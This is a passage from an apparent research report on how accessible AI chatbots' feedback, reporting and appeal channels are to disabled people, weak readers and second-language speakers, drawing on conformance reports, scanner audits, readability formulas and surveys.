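For its *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025), Google tested the Gemini web application in Chrome on Windows, using NVDA, manual checks and automated tools. The report is fairly candid about faults. It lists 31 pages and tasks, including making a quiz, renaming a customised version of Gemini and exporting a draft to Google Docs. None of their names refers to rating or reporting a response. One item, "Options menu", might include a feedback control, but Google doesn't explain which menu it means.

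The two tasks closest to rating an answer are "New chat" and "Edit and Regenerate response". These are the failures that Google lists for them and for the unexplained menu, leaving out those that concern only contrast and page width:

| Criterion and fault | New chat | Edit and Regenerate response | Options menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3.2: users may not notice new or changed content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
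| 2.1.1: some functions don't work by keyboard | Yes | No | No |
| 2.2.1: content disappears after a fixed time | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2.4.3: keyboard lands on hidden or empty elements | No | Yes | No |
| 2.4.6: buttons with different functions share a label | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5.3: name in the code lacks the visible label | No | No | Yes |
| 3.3.2: form fields lack labels | No | Yes | No |
| 4.1.2: code omits or misstates what a control is or its state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

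Several of these faults would matter a great deal in a feedback form. If a field has no label, the user may not know what to type, and if "Send" and "Cancel" have the same label, a blind user may not be able to tell them apart. But Google names only the page, not the control, so the faults may be elsewhere on the page. For "New chat", it reports that keyboard users can't perform some functions but doesn't specify which.

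Google also reports that Gemini only partially supports the criterion on status messages. The faulty pages include image generation, file uploads and searching past chats, but none of the three in the table. This could still be consistent with wiscer's silent answers three months later, if the testers decided that a finished answer isn't a status message. Google does list "New chat" under a different criterion, 1.3.2, because users may not become aware of new content.

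The report shows some signs of careless editing, such as a note that calls the product Google Docs. Google also marks the requirements on support services, which include accommodating the communication needs of disabled customers, as not applicable because it says it provides no such services for the application. If Google doesn't count Gemini's feedback tool as a support service and doesn't list it among the tested tasks, no part of the report clearly covers it. Adding a 32nd task called "Rate a response and send a comment" would make the coverage explicit.

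The other leading companies publish less about their chatbots. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) found no public conformance report for ChatGPT. Anthropic's May 2026 report covers the Claude Enterprise app for iPhones and iPads and describes better reading order in VoiceOver, adequate button sizes and improved contrast. The app is a different product from the website wiscer tested, so neither set of findings can confirm or refute the other.

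Microsoft lets buyers search for reports by product name. The company says on its *Accessibility Conformance Reports* page that its testing commonly includes functional tests by disabled people, which goes further than Google's description of its own tests. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, publishes its reports separately and lists 12 that cover its Copilot coding assistant and related products (GitHub, 2026).

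One of these, GitHub's report on Copilot for Pull Requests (2026), covers a tool that reviews proposed code changes. It lists 13 outstanding issues, including one with status messages, and rates them all as low priority. Its stated scope mentions Copilot's reviews but not rating them. GitHub doesn't say where each fault occurs. Google does, but it gives no priorities, so a buyer can't tell from either report both whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are affected and how badly.

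GitHub rates an issue as high priority if it blocks "core functionality" with no known workaround, and as medium priority if it blocks something less central. Sending feedback is hardly the core function of a coding assistant, so a thumbs-down button that no blind programmer could press would probably rank as medium. This is a defensible way to schedule repairs, but it means GitHub would fix faults in the main features before fixing the control people need to report faults.

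### What automated scans miss

Buyers and researchers who distrust suppliers' accounts can run a free scanner on a page and get a result in seconds. The results are easy to over-read. Lighthouse, Google's scanner, applies a series of checks that the page either passes or fails, and calculates

score = 100 × (weight of the checks passed) ÷ (weight of all the checks that apply)

If 20 checks applied and had equal weight (the real weights differ), a page that failed only the check for button names would score 95. It would get this high score even if the failed check concerned the only button a particular user needed.

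Leporini and colleagues found this kind of gap in practice. Lighthouse scored all four chatbots above 90% for accessibility. A second scanner, WAVE, found unlabelled form controls on every site except Gemini's, and picture buttons without text on ChatGPT and Perplexity. The experts then read parts of the code and confirmed most of the problems, including some that Lighthouse had missed. Many of Lighthouse's few warnings were false alarms about elements that users never see.

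Two accessibility scanners can rank products in opposite orders. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes a comparison of ChatGPT with Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. Bard passed a scanner called AChecker, but another scanner, WAVE, found 26 issues with the code that describes its controls to assistive technology. ChatGPT failed AChecker, but WAVE found no such issues. Someone who ran only one of the scanners would have had no good reason to trust its ranking, which may have been wrong.

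The largest audit of chatbots, *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (Rajmohan, Desai and Das, 2025), relies heavily on scanners. It covers 106 chatbots that worked in a desktop browser, out of 322 found through directories, academic papers and searches such as "top 10 chatbots in banking". The 106 included full-page chatbots and customer service widgets in the corners of other websites. The researchers scanned them with Google's Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights and with Siteimprove's checker, and used Microsoft's Accessibility Insights for manual checks.

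More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility issue, although the average Lighthouse accessibility score was 87.4 out of 100. Some of the worst chatbots had pop-up windows that assistive technology couldn't use, or a keyboard order that broke down partway. Either problem would be serious in a feedback form. The paper's summary also reports that 45% of chatbots lacked proper structure or misused the code that identifies controls to screen readers, but the results section gives almost the same figure as a share of issues, so the figure is best left aside.

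The 80% figure is probably a fair sign that critical issues are common among ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't measure the share that disabled people can't use. The sample wasn't random, no disabled users took part, and a critical issue may be in a part of the page that few people use. PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse to produce its accessibility score, so the close agreement between the two tools, which Rajmohan and colleagues treat as a sign of reliability, is weak support.

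A scan of a chatbot's opening page may also miss the feedback controls, because the thumbs appear only under an answer and the form only after the user presses one. Even a scan at the right moment can show only that a button has a name, not whether the name makes sense, whether the screen reader moves into the form, or whether a confirmation arrives in time to be useful. Leporini and colleagues cite a 2005 comparison of ways to find problems for blind users, in which several evaluators working independently did better than individuals, and did best with a screen reader.

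### Speech input, switches and cognitive disabilities

Almost all of this evidence concerns blind people. Someone with limited use of their hands may see the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but have trouble pressing them.

Speech input users typically operate a button by saying "click" and the words on it. This works only if the button's name in the code contains those words, as criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name, requires. Faulkner found a ChatGPT button that displayed "Advanced Voice is now ChatGPT Voice" but was named "Open info modal" in the code. A user who read the button aloud would get no response. Google reports the same kind of fault in Gemini's "Options menu".

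A thumb icon has no words on it, so the criterion doesn't apply and the page can pass. A speech user still has to guess the button's hidden name. "Click thumbs down" may fail if the developer called it "Bad response". Speech software can generally number everything on the screen so that the user can say a number instead, but this adds a step. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends high-contrast thumbs with the words "Share feedback" in bold above them. The words would help people notice the control, but they describe the pair of thumbs, so a speech user would still need to know what to call each one.

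Switch users usually wait while software highlights each item in turn, then press the switch when it reaches the one they want. In the invented conversation with five buttons under each answer, reaching a thumbs-down 23 buttons away would take 23 seconds at one item per second. A late press selects the next button instead. Better software shortens the wait by grouping items, but only if the page's code shows which buttons belong together.

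Some people with motor disabilities have described using chatbots, but none of this testimony is about rating answers. *Accessibility changes benefit everyone*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objects to ChatGPT's thin scrollbars, which hide themselves and override the settings on the user's computer. Anyone who can't grab the scrollbar will have trouble getting back to an earlier answer to rate it. The Digital Accessibility Centre's *AI, Accessibility, and Trust* describes Siân, a woman with limited dexterity, making a table in ChatGPT with one spoken instruction. The same table usually takes her around 45 minutes in Microsoft Word. For her, the chatbot's great advantage is that she doesn't have to use menus. A feedback form with a menu of reasons would make her use one again to report a bad answer.

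Voice control isn't reliable for everybody, either. In a slide in *Can your AI pass the accessibility test?*, Gustafson cites Microsoft's product data as the source for a report that users abandoned 37% of voice-initiated Copilot tasks partway in 2025. The figure isn't broken down by disability and comes without reasons, so it can't show that disabled people fare worse. People who can't speak should have no special difficulty with on-screen thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Google reports that every function of Gemini works without speech. They would have difficulty with a smart speaker that accepts complaints only by voice.

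The evidence is thinnest for cognitive disabilities. Google reports that Gemini partially supports use by people with limited language, cognitive and learning abilities. The faults it links to this include messages that vanish before someone has finished reading them and a new window that opens unexpectedly when the user fills in a field. If a confirmation vanishes, a person with a memory impairment may not know whether they sent the report. WCAG criterion 3.2.6 requires help and contact options to keep the same relative position from page to page. This helps people who rely on routine, but it applies only within one website, so OpenAI's reporting menus could pass even though they differ between devices.

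### Logins, puzzles and proof of identity

Some feedback channels require an account, so people who can't log in can't use them. In 2023 Michigan State University found that when a screen reader user entered a wrong password for ChatGPT, or chose one that was too weak, the page gave no audible error. The cursor stayed in the password field, and the requirements for a new password appeared only after the field. A blind person could type the same rejected password several times without learning what was wrong.

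Websites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. Criterion 3.3.8, an AA criterion in the newest version of WCAG, prohibits logins that depend on remembering a password or solving a puzzle unless the site offers another method or help with the test. Google reports that Gemini meets this criterion. But the criterion covers only logins, so it doesn't apply to a puzzle on a complaint form that needs no account. It also allows tests in which people recognise objects, such as picking out the photos that contain a bus, which a blind person can't do.

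An older criterion, 1.1.1, fills part of the gap. It requires an alternative CAPTCHA that uses a different sense, usually sound. An audio version helps most blind people, but it is useless to someone who is deafblind and reads the screen in braille. It may also be hard for a second-language speaker, who has to type distorted words. No study appears to have counted how many AI companies put CAPTCHAs in front of their complaint forms, or how many disabled people give up there.

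Proof of identity raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI asks for it from people who want false personal data removed from ChatGPT's answers. If that means photographing an identity card, a blind applicant has to aim the camera and judge whether the picture is sharp. Blind users of photo-description apps told Alharbi and colleagues that they found this hard. Someone with a tremor may struggle to hold the phone still. A company has good reason to check identity before changing a chatbot's answers about a named person, but it would exclude fewer people if it accepted more than one form of proof.

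### Reporting a fault in the interface itself

A blind user who finds that a button doesn't work has valuable feedback but has to report it through the same interface. Darren12 reported the faulty menu through ChatGPT's own chat and was "unsure how effective that will be". Radix emailed Anthropic's support staff about Claude, and the forum user with the scrollbar problem emailed OpenAI's. None of the three mentions a reply.

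Some companies offer a separate route for accessibility problems. Microsoft runs a Disability Answer Desk, a support service for disabled customers, for products such as Windows and Microsoft 365. GitHub directs questions about its accessibility conformance reports to a public discussion page, and Google gives an email address for questions about its own. These two contacts are more likely to reach someone familiar with screen readers, but users have to know about conformance reports to find them.

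The people who wrote these complaints are unusually skilled with technology. Radix can write a script to repair a website, and the members of Darren12's forum swapped advanced NVDA commands to get round the broken menu. One member, who had carefully tested the fault in both the website and the Windows app, asked how to file a bug report for ChatGPT, but nobody answered, though the thread ran for another ten days.

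## Can people with limited reading or English find and understand the forms?

The man at Level 1 from the earlier example can press the thumbs-down but gets stuck on the form it opens. To appeal or report something illegal, he has to read much more.

Nobody appears to have measured how many people give up on these forms because of limited reading or English. The evidence is a study of feedback controls conducted by and with fluent readers, readability scores calculated by formula for companies' policies, and the forms and help pages themselves. It suggests that most people can give a simple thumbs-down, but that making a complaint someone can act on often requires confident written English.

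### Controls that fluent readers misread

The most detailed study of these controls is *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, by Alisa Frik, Julia Bernd and two researchers at eBay, which funded the work. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search. In March 2025, eight of the products had no dedicated way to give feedback, including Yelp's and Tripadvisor's AI assistants.

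Next, 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, watched recordings of people giving feedback on websites and phones. Each rated three products on 11 criteria, such as how easily a user could find the feedback control. Dedicated chatbots scored no better than shopping tools. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype form. The researchers asked them to imagine a problem with an AI feature, such as biased or inaccurate output, and to report it while thinking aloud.

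Some websites showed the feedback control only when the user hovered over the answer with a mouse. Some phone apps required a long press on the answer and then a choice from a menu, and users have to know about the long press already or find it by accident. Giving feedback generally took more steps on a phone, and some products accepted it on their website but not on a phone, which shuts out people who have only a phone. Others changed the wording or order of the choices between website and phone. This inconvenieces everyone, but it is worse for slow readers who remember choices by their position rather than their wording.

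Many products showed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons without any words. Some labels were vague, such as "Report", "Downvote" or "How'd we do?", and a learner of English may not recognise "How'd". The choices inside the forms were often harder to understand, such as "overactive refusal" (the AI turned down a harmless request), "text rendering" (how it drew the letters in a picture) and "UI bug" (a fault in the buttons or menus). One form offered "Being lazy" without explaining what that means for a chatbot. Even the eBay staff found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

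Frik and colleagues wrote plainer choices for their prototype, and most testers found most of them clear. But testers took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment or bullying. They also doubted they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. Most didn't realise they could pick more than one problem. Some thought the text box for "any other feedback" was only for problems missing from the list, so they might have left out details of the problem they had selected.

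All 13 testers were native or fully proficient English speakers and had passed attention checks. The researchers also excluded products that weren't available in English. The study therefore identifies likely barriers for weak readers and second-language speakers, but it doesn't measure how many of these people the barriers stop. Still, if fluent adults misread "unsafe" in a quiet interview, people who struggle with short texts will probably misread such labels more often.

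Serious complaints involved the most reading. The routes for reporting legal problems usually had more steps than ordinary feedback, with far too much text and unexplained legal terms. Testers who imagined a serious harm also tended to skip the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at first, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote. In ChatGPT, they would miss the "Safety or Legal concern" option, which users reach through the thumbs-down button.

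Some products sent the vote as soon as the user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only then showed the notice about what data would go with it. Others submitted the whole report when the user picked a reason, so a person who presses "overactive refusal" to find out what it means may file that complaint by accident.

### What better forms would look like

Besides the labelled thumbs, Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight ready-made reasons, ending in "Other", with the instruction "Choose all that apply". They say everything after the thumb should be optional, the form should be the same on phones and computers, and a separate "Report a problem" link should serve people who don't think to use the thumbs. They also recommend that designers replace "bias" with words like "unfair" or "one-sided", put the privacy notice beside the Submit button, and link the notice to a page about feedback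 alone. Ideally, they say, designers should also test whether users understand the wording.

Most of this should help weak readers, even though the researchers didn't design it for them. Ready-made reasons are especially useful to somebody who can read a few words but can't write a paragraph, because they let that person tell the company what was wrong, which a thumbs-down alone doesn't.

Some of the researchers' recommendations would not help weak readers. They suggest a confirmation that disappears after two seconds, although the message in their prototype stayed for six and some testers wanted about ten to decide whether to withdraw their feedback. A slow reader could miss a two-second message. One of their proposed labels is "Offensive or biased", despite their own advice about "bias". Testers preferred "Technical problem" to "There was a technical problem" because it was quicker to read.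 That may also be true for weak readers, but only a test with them could settle it. eBay plans to use a version of the prototype and could run that test.

### Scoring a form with a formula

Writers often check how hard a text is with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs. *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (2025), which scored ChatGPT's answers to exam questions, gives the example of a text at 10.2, which calls for at least a tenth-grade education, reached at about 15 or 16. The formula is

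grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Long sentences raise the first term and long words raise the second. OpenAI's web form for reporting content has a four-sentence passage for people who think the content is illegal:

| Sentence beginning | Words | Syllables |
|---|---|---|
| "Your assistance helps us" | 11 | 17 |
| "If you think" | 13 | 19 |
| "Whenever possible" | 9 | 19 |
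| "Without enough information" | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 46 | 75 |

The average sentence has 46 ÷ 4 = 11.5 words, and the average word has 75 ÷ 46 = 1.63 syllables. The grade is 0.39 × 11.5 + 11.8 × 1.63 − 15.59, or about 8.1, which corresponds to age 13 or 14. This is good for a legal form. The declaration that users accept by pressing Submit has 24 words and 36 syllables, which gives it a grade of 11.5.

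The third sentence of the passage, "Whenever possible, include the specific law that was violated", scores 12.8 on its own because its words are long. OpenAI could instead write "Name the law they broke", which scores −1.8, below first-grade level. But the user would still have to know which law was broken, and the formula doesn't measure the knowledge needed to answer a question.

The sentence that opens the appeal instructions in Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also scores between 12 and 13, but mainly because it is 29 words long, as most of its words are short. In it, Anthropic asks people who think their account was wrongly closed to go to the website, log in with the banned account and fill out a form. Giving each step its own sentence, with nearly the same wording, would lower the grade to about 4.5. This would help slow readers, who could do one step at a time, but the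 score would improve without any explanation of "terminated" or "banned account".

On buttons and menus, the formula breaks down. It was built for running prose, and a label has no sentence to average over. If each label counts as one sentence, the results are absurd:

| Label | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 1 | 1 | −3.4 |
| UI bug | 2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 3 | 2.9 |
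| Safety or Legal concern | 4 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Other | 1 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Bias | 1 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Overactive refusal | 2 | 7 | 26.5 |

The readability formula scores "UI bug" as easy as "Wrong answer", and "Other" as hard as "Bias". It does flag "overactive refusal" as difficult, but only because the phrase is long.

The formula also cannot compare languages, because its constants were fitted to English. The German for "privacy policy" is "Datenschutzerklärung", a single word with the same six syllables. As labels, the English scores 20.6 and the German 55.6, though the word is ordinary to German speakers. Chinese has no spaces between words, so even the word count depends on how software divides the text. An English score is also a poor guide to what second-language readers will understand. OpenAI's declaration includes the phrase "in good faith", three one-syllable words that lower the grade.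 A learner can know all three and still not understand that the phrase means "honestly".

### Why the accessibility standard rarely helps

W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.5 Reading Level (Level AAA)*, which explains the WCAG criterion, also measures reading level in school years. It sets the limit at nine years of school, not counting names and titles, so OpenAI's passage, at grade 8.1, would probably pass. For harder texts, a company could provide a plain summary, pictures, a recording or a sign language version. The working group chose reading level because it found no way to test whether a writer had used the clearest language possible.

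A page in two languages must pass the criterion in each language that makes up at least 5% of the page, but neither has to be a language the reader knows.

Laws and buyers usually require nothing above level AA, so few companies have to meet even this modest test. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Activity 5*, part of a guide to accessible web writing, warns that developers may therefore treat the criterion as optional, but it still advises writing for a reader in grade 8 or 9. Producing a plain version of a form of a few hundred words is rarely difficult, though it is much harder to do the same for the policies behind the form.

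### Policies at university level

People who want to know whether a company must correct a false statement about them often end up reading its privacy policy. Frik and colleagues found that "Learn more" links in feedback forms usually went to general pages about the product, some of them policy documents. These pages rarely explained what happens to feedback.

In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the reading grade level of successive privacy policies from nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The median rose from 14.77 in 2023 to 15.74 in 2025, about the level of someone finishing a university degree. Earlier research found medians of 11.9 in 2000 and 13.2 in 2019 for the policies of websites and other general software. The AI policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than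 the 2019 average for general software.

Some of that gap may be due to the passage of time, because Tao and colleagues had no 2025 policies from ordinary software companies to compare. They also left out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI. Legal lists can produce very long sentences that are easier to follow than their grade level suggests. Even if the true level were two grades lower, the policies would be too hard for most people who find an ordinary form difficult.

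The policies would still be vague in plainer words. About three quarters of the sentences in the 2025 policies contained a hedging word such as "might" or "sometimes", close to the 72% found in ordinary software policies in 2021. xAI promises "reasonable efforts" to correct inaccurate personal information in its chatbot's answers but warns that this "may not be feasible". A lawyer can see how little this commits the company to, but someone who reads word by word may finish the sentence without knowing whether it is worth asking for a correction.

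Two other companies attach heavier legal language to the report itself. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* says that users who report content give the company a right to access it, worldwide and for as long as the intellectual property rights last. Staff need access to review a report, but the wording makes it sound as if users are signing something away. OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* has users declare "under penalty of perjury" that they may act for the copyright owner, and warns that OpenAI may pass their email address to the person who posted the material. US copyright law requires a declaration of that kind, so OpenAI can't drop it, but it could explain it, for instance by adding that an honest mistake is not perjury.

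Few figures comparable to Tao and colleagues' exist for appeal pages or for the letters that announce automated decisions. The grades above come from single passages and cannot be generalized to companies' forms. More importantly, no study appears to have asked people with low literacy to read an AI company's reporting or appeal form and explain what they are supposed to do. A useful test would be to give them a chatbot answer with a known error, ask them to report it, and check whether a reviewer could identify the error from their report.

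### A translated menu and an English form

The newly arrived engineer reads well, but not in the local language, so it matters which parts of the route are in a language she knows. The chatbots themselves support many languages. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's menus follow the language of the user's device if OpenAI supports it. Mistral AI offers its chatbot's menus in several languages, according to *How can I change my language settings?*. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists menus in ten languages, including Hindi and Indonesian, and says people can chat with Claude in any language.

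The pages about complaints are less fully translated. The Italian version of OpenAI's page on moderation and appeals, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, has an Italian title and menus, but its body was still in English when OpenAI last updated it in July 2026. The English text includes the instructions for appealing and the warning about misusing the complaints process. An Italian user who can't read English could therefore find the right page after OpenAI closes their account but not understand how to appeal.

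OpenAI's *개인정보 보호 및 정책*, the Korean index of help articles on privacy and policies, is only partly in Korean. The entries on reporting content and on removing personal data have Korean titles and summaries. Many of the others have a Korean title but an English summary, including the one on how OpenAI identifies harmful content.

OpenAI's article on shared links, which a Malay reader may get in English, is not written in plain English. It opens with the news that shared links are "GA" (industry shorthand for "generally available") on the web and iPhones and "coming soon" on Android, although OpenAI's main reporting article already has instructions for Android. In those Android instructions, one step is to scroll to the bottom of the shared page and the next is to scroll to the top. A fluent reader will guess that this is an editing mistake, but a learner may well assume they have misunderstood.

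Claude's menus and Anthropic's help centre also come in different languages. In June 2025 the help centre's language menu had 12 entries, including Russian and two forms of Chinese, but not Hindi. If that hasn't changed, a Hindi speaker can use Claude with Hindi menus but won't find a Hindi option in the help centre that explains how to appeal. A language menu also doesn't show which articles Anthropic has translated, as OpenAI's half-translated pages illustrate.

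Asking a person for help may work better. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* says support is available in "most languages" and switches to English for the rest. It doesn't list the supported languages, so users have to write in to find out whether theirs is included. The conversation starts with a virtual assistant, and a human joins only if the assistant can't solve the problem.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which explains how people in the European Union can contact the company, asks for messages in English and says OpenAI will reply in English to messages in any language. The request appears in the part for government authorities, above the separate instructions for users, so it probably doesn't apply to ordinary complaints. But someone with weak English would struggle to work that out from the order of the headings, and may reasonably conclude that a complaint in Portuguese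 is unwelcome.

OpenAI's report form has no note on which languages its reviewers accept. The company could presumably translate a report with its own models in seconds. It could easily add a sentence above the text box, in the language of the user's device, to let users know they can write in any language. This would help the engineer more than a translated privacy policy would.

### Can people report a problem by speaking?

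People who can't write a complaint can often explain it aloud. Frik and colleagues suggest voice feedback as a way to include people with lower literacy or low vision, though they didn't build or test it. Some of their testers expected to be able to report a serious problem by telling the chatbot about it.

OpenAI has a telephone line, which an AI agent answers, and callers don't need an account. But according to OpenAI's *AI phone support*, the agent can't submit a report, start an account review or transfer the caller to a person. For harmful or illegal content, it directs callers to the reporting tool inside ChatGPT or to the web form. OpenAI warns callers not to assume that the call has created a report. A caller could therefore describe a dangerous answer without anyone receiving a complaint, even though OpenAI may use the recording to train its models.

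OpenAI lists phone numbers only for the United States, Canada and Australia, and says it may block people who call the line from an unsupported region. Yet its page for EU users gives them the American number. The page prints part of that number as the letters GPT, so callers have to match letters to keys before dialling.

People can use ChatGPT by telephone, but OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT* sends callers who want to give feedback on a refused request to its help site. Requiring a website is odd for a service that should suit people who find screens or reading difficult.

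Anthropic also requires appeals in writing. According to Anthropic, a user must log in and fill out a form to contest a ban, or send an email to contest a warning.

Most phones can read a page aloud and turn speech into text, so the man at Level 1 could listen to a form and dictate his answer. This is probably the best spoken option he has today, but it works only if he knows about both features and the phone supports his language and accent. He also has to check the dictated text, and he may not read well enough to notice that the phone has turned "can't take this medicine" into "can take this medicine". Sending a recording with the report would avoid that risk, because the reviewer could hear what he said.

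## Who sends feedback, and how many reports are missing?

None of the leading AI companies appears to publish a breakdown of its feedback by disability, reading skill or first language. Surveys suggest that most disabled people who have trouble with a website don't tell its owner, although the best-known figure is less reliable than it looks. Researchers who study complaints to city governments and consumer agencies have found ways to estimate how many reports are missing, and AI companies could use some of these methods.

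### People who already give feedback

The most detailed evidence on who rates chatbot answers is still Cooper and Zafiroglu's May 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. Of the 526 respondents, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29.0% had written a comment. Among all respondents, 63.1% were men, over three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and only 12 were 55 or older. Those who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to have written a comment, so technically experienced people may have had more influence on which faults OpenAI understood.

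The 76.0% describes the survey's respondents, not all ChatGPT users. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited on forums for active users and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, where they used a short questionnaire about chatbot use and feedback to decide whom to invite. The male majority doesn't show that men are keener to give feedback, because men and women in the 2023 survey didn't differ significantly in their use of thumbs or comments. Men also made up 80% of ChatGPT's users when it launched in 2022, though most users were women by September 2025, according to *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025).

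Of the 442 people who rated how easy it was to send feedback, 95.1% called it extremely or somewhat easy, four called it somewhat difficult, and nobody called it extremely difficult. This can't show that the controls are accessible, because the survey put the question only to people who had managed to send feedback. If 100 blind people tried to rate an answer, 90 gave up, and the other ten found it easy, such a survey would report that 100% found it easy. This is a real concern because ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were still unlabelled for screen readers that month.

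Of the 78 respondents who had never used the built-in feedback features, 27 (34.6%) didn't know the features existed, and another seven were unsure how to use them. Another 21 lacked the time or interest. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback wouldn't help. These respondents were people who answer online surveys, so the share who don't know about the features may well be higher among people who are less comfortable online.

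The published results cover respondents' age, gender, region, language and experience with AI, but not disability or reading skill. In the survey, 118 respondents (22.7%) said they had met barriers to using ChatGPT or sending feedback. The most common were internet connection and language, although everyone recruited through Prolific had to report fluency in English. The 118 might include a blind person who couldn't tell the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons apart, but the results don't separate trouble with feedback from trouble with ChatGPT itself.

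### Most answers get no rating

Ratings are rare even among people who should find the buttons easy to use. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 replies, or 0.6%. Most of the replies presumably contained nothing to report, so this figure doesn't measure the share of problems that developers reported.

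Nam and colleagues also used a language model to classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. About 7% of all messages, or some 2,500, were negative. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down, there would have been only one thumbs-down for every 12 or 13 negative messages.

Reading the tone of messages could pick up feedback from people who can type or dictate but can't operate the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Blind users of Be My AI, for instance, used the chat to tell the app it was wrong. The method would miss anyone who believed a false answer, and it requires the company to analyse conversations that users never chose to send as feedback. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the software's label was right for 75% of messages and for 85% of those they judged negative. The software was tested on professional developers, so it might do worse with people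 who write bluntly because their English is limited.

Ratings may also be more positive than messages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, reports that thumbs-up made up 75.7% of a set of ratings from October 2024 and 73.4% of a set from November. Among the Google developers' messages, negative ones outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The products and users differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Who's in Charge?* also notes that people who rate answers choose to do so and may not resemble other users. It lists 42,857 ratings for each month, presumably because the researchers drew equal samples, so the figures don't show how often Claude's users rate answers.

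### Do only 1 in 10 disabled people complain?

According to a guide from Scope, a British disability charity, only 1 in 10 disabled people who meet barriers online complain, and the other nine give up or take their business elsewhere. Scope gives no source or date for this claim. Paul Smyth of Barclays bank, who wrote the guide, also wrote most of the original text of AbilityNet's *How to complain about inaccessible websites*, which makes nearly the same claim. AbilityNet, a charity that helps disabled people use technology, attributes it to a 2016 survey.

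*The Click-Away Pound Report 2016* (Williams and Brownlow, 2016) describes a survey of 362 disabled people, 280 of them in the UK, who answered questions about online shopping between January and July 2016. Among those whose disability affects how they use the internet, 71% said they would leave a shopping site that was hard to use, 11% would get help from someone else, and 7% would phone the site's helpline. Williams and Brownlow conclude that more than 90% of customers who have difficulty won't contact the business.

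The "1 in 10" is therefore probably 7% rounded up, and even the 7% includes people who would phone for help rather than to complain. About 71% of the participants, or roughly 257 people, had access needs, and 7% of them is only about 18 people. The claim about the other nine is even less precise, since some would ask a friend for help and carry on. In a separate survey by Scope, half of the disabled people who had problems buying something online did not buy it, so the other half presumably did.

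Freeney Williams' *Click-Away Pound 2019* (2020), which repeated the consultancy's earlier survey, reports that 8% of participants would contact the site's owner and 69% would leave. The earlier results were similar. Participants in the earlier survey chose to take part, often after hearing about it from disability organisations, and described what they would do rather than keeping a record of what they did. Williams runs the consultancy, which sells accessibility advice, so he has an interest in showing that businesses lose customers without knowing it.

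The survey's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Most people without disabilities probably don't phone a shop about its website either, so the 7% figure can't show that disabled people complain less than others. The finding also applies to some AI systems better than others. Chatbot users can switch to another chatbot, much as shoppers can switch shops, but someone whose benefits claim has been wrongly refused can't go to another welfare office.

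Still, the participants had good reasons not to phone. One said that staff at large companies knew nothing about screen readers and had asked them to turn off their speakers.

Interviews for a European project suggest that many disabled people tell someone about accessibility barriers, but not anyone who could remove them. UPowerWAD's *Methodological Toolkit* (2024) draws on interviews with 37 disabled people about public-sector websites, which in the European Union must offer a way to report accessibility problems. At least 84% had told somebody about a barrier, but only 38% regularly gave formal feedback. Among those who gave none, half couldn't find the channel, 20% didn't know that one existed, and another 20% didn't want to give feedback.

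The 38% is far above the 7% in the shopping survey, but UPowerWAD warns that many of its interviewees were already interested in accessibility or active in disability organisations. Use seems to be much lower among the general public. Most EU countries told the European Commission in 2021 that they had received little or almost no feedback. UPowerWAD's *Practical Guidelines* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, citing the Commission's review.

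### Few reports can hide a lot of harm

Counted by person rather than by answer, the number of reports from a group is:

reports = people × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the share of people the system harms. The reporting rate here is the share of those harmed who send a report, and the harmed include people who never noticed the error.

Take an invented chatbot with 100,000 users, 10,000 of whom use a screen reader. It harms screen reader users twice as often as other users, but they are only a fifth as likely to report it:

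| | Other users | Screen reader users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm rate | 2% | 4% |
| People harmed | 1,800 | 400 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 2% |
| Reports | 180 | 8 |
| Share of all harm | 82% | 18% |
| Share of all reports | 96% | 4% |

Screen reader users suffer 18% of the harm but send 4% of the reports. Even after adjusting for the size of each group, the company would wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safer for screen reader users, because it receives 0.8 reports per 1,000 of them and 2 per 1,000 other users.

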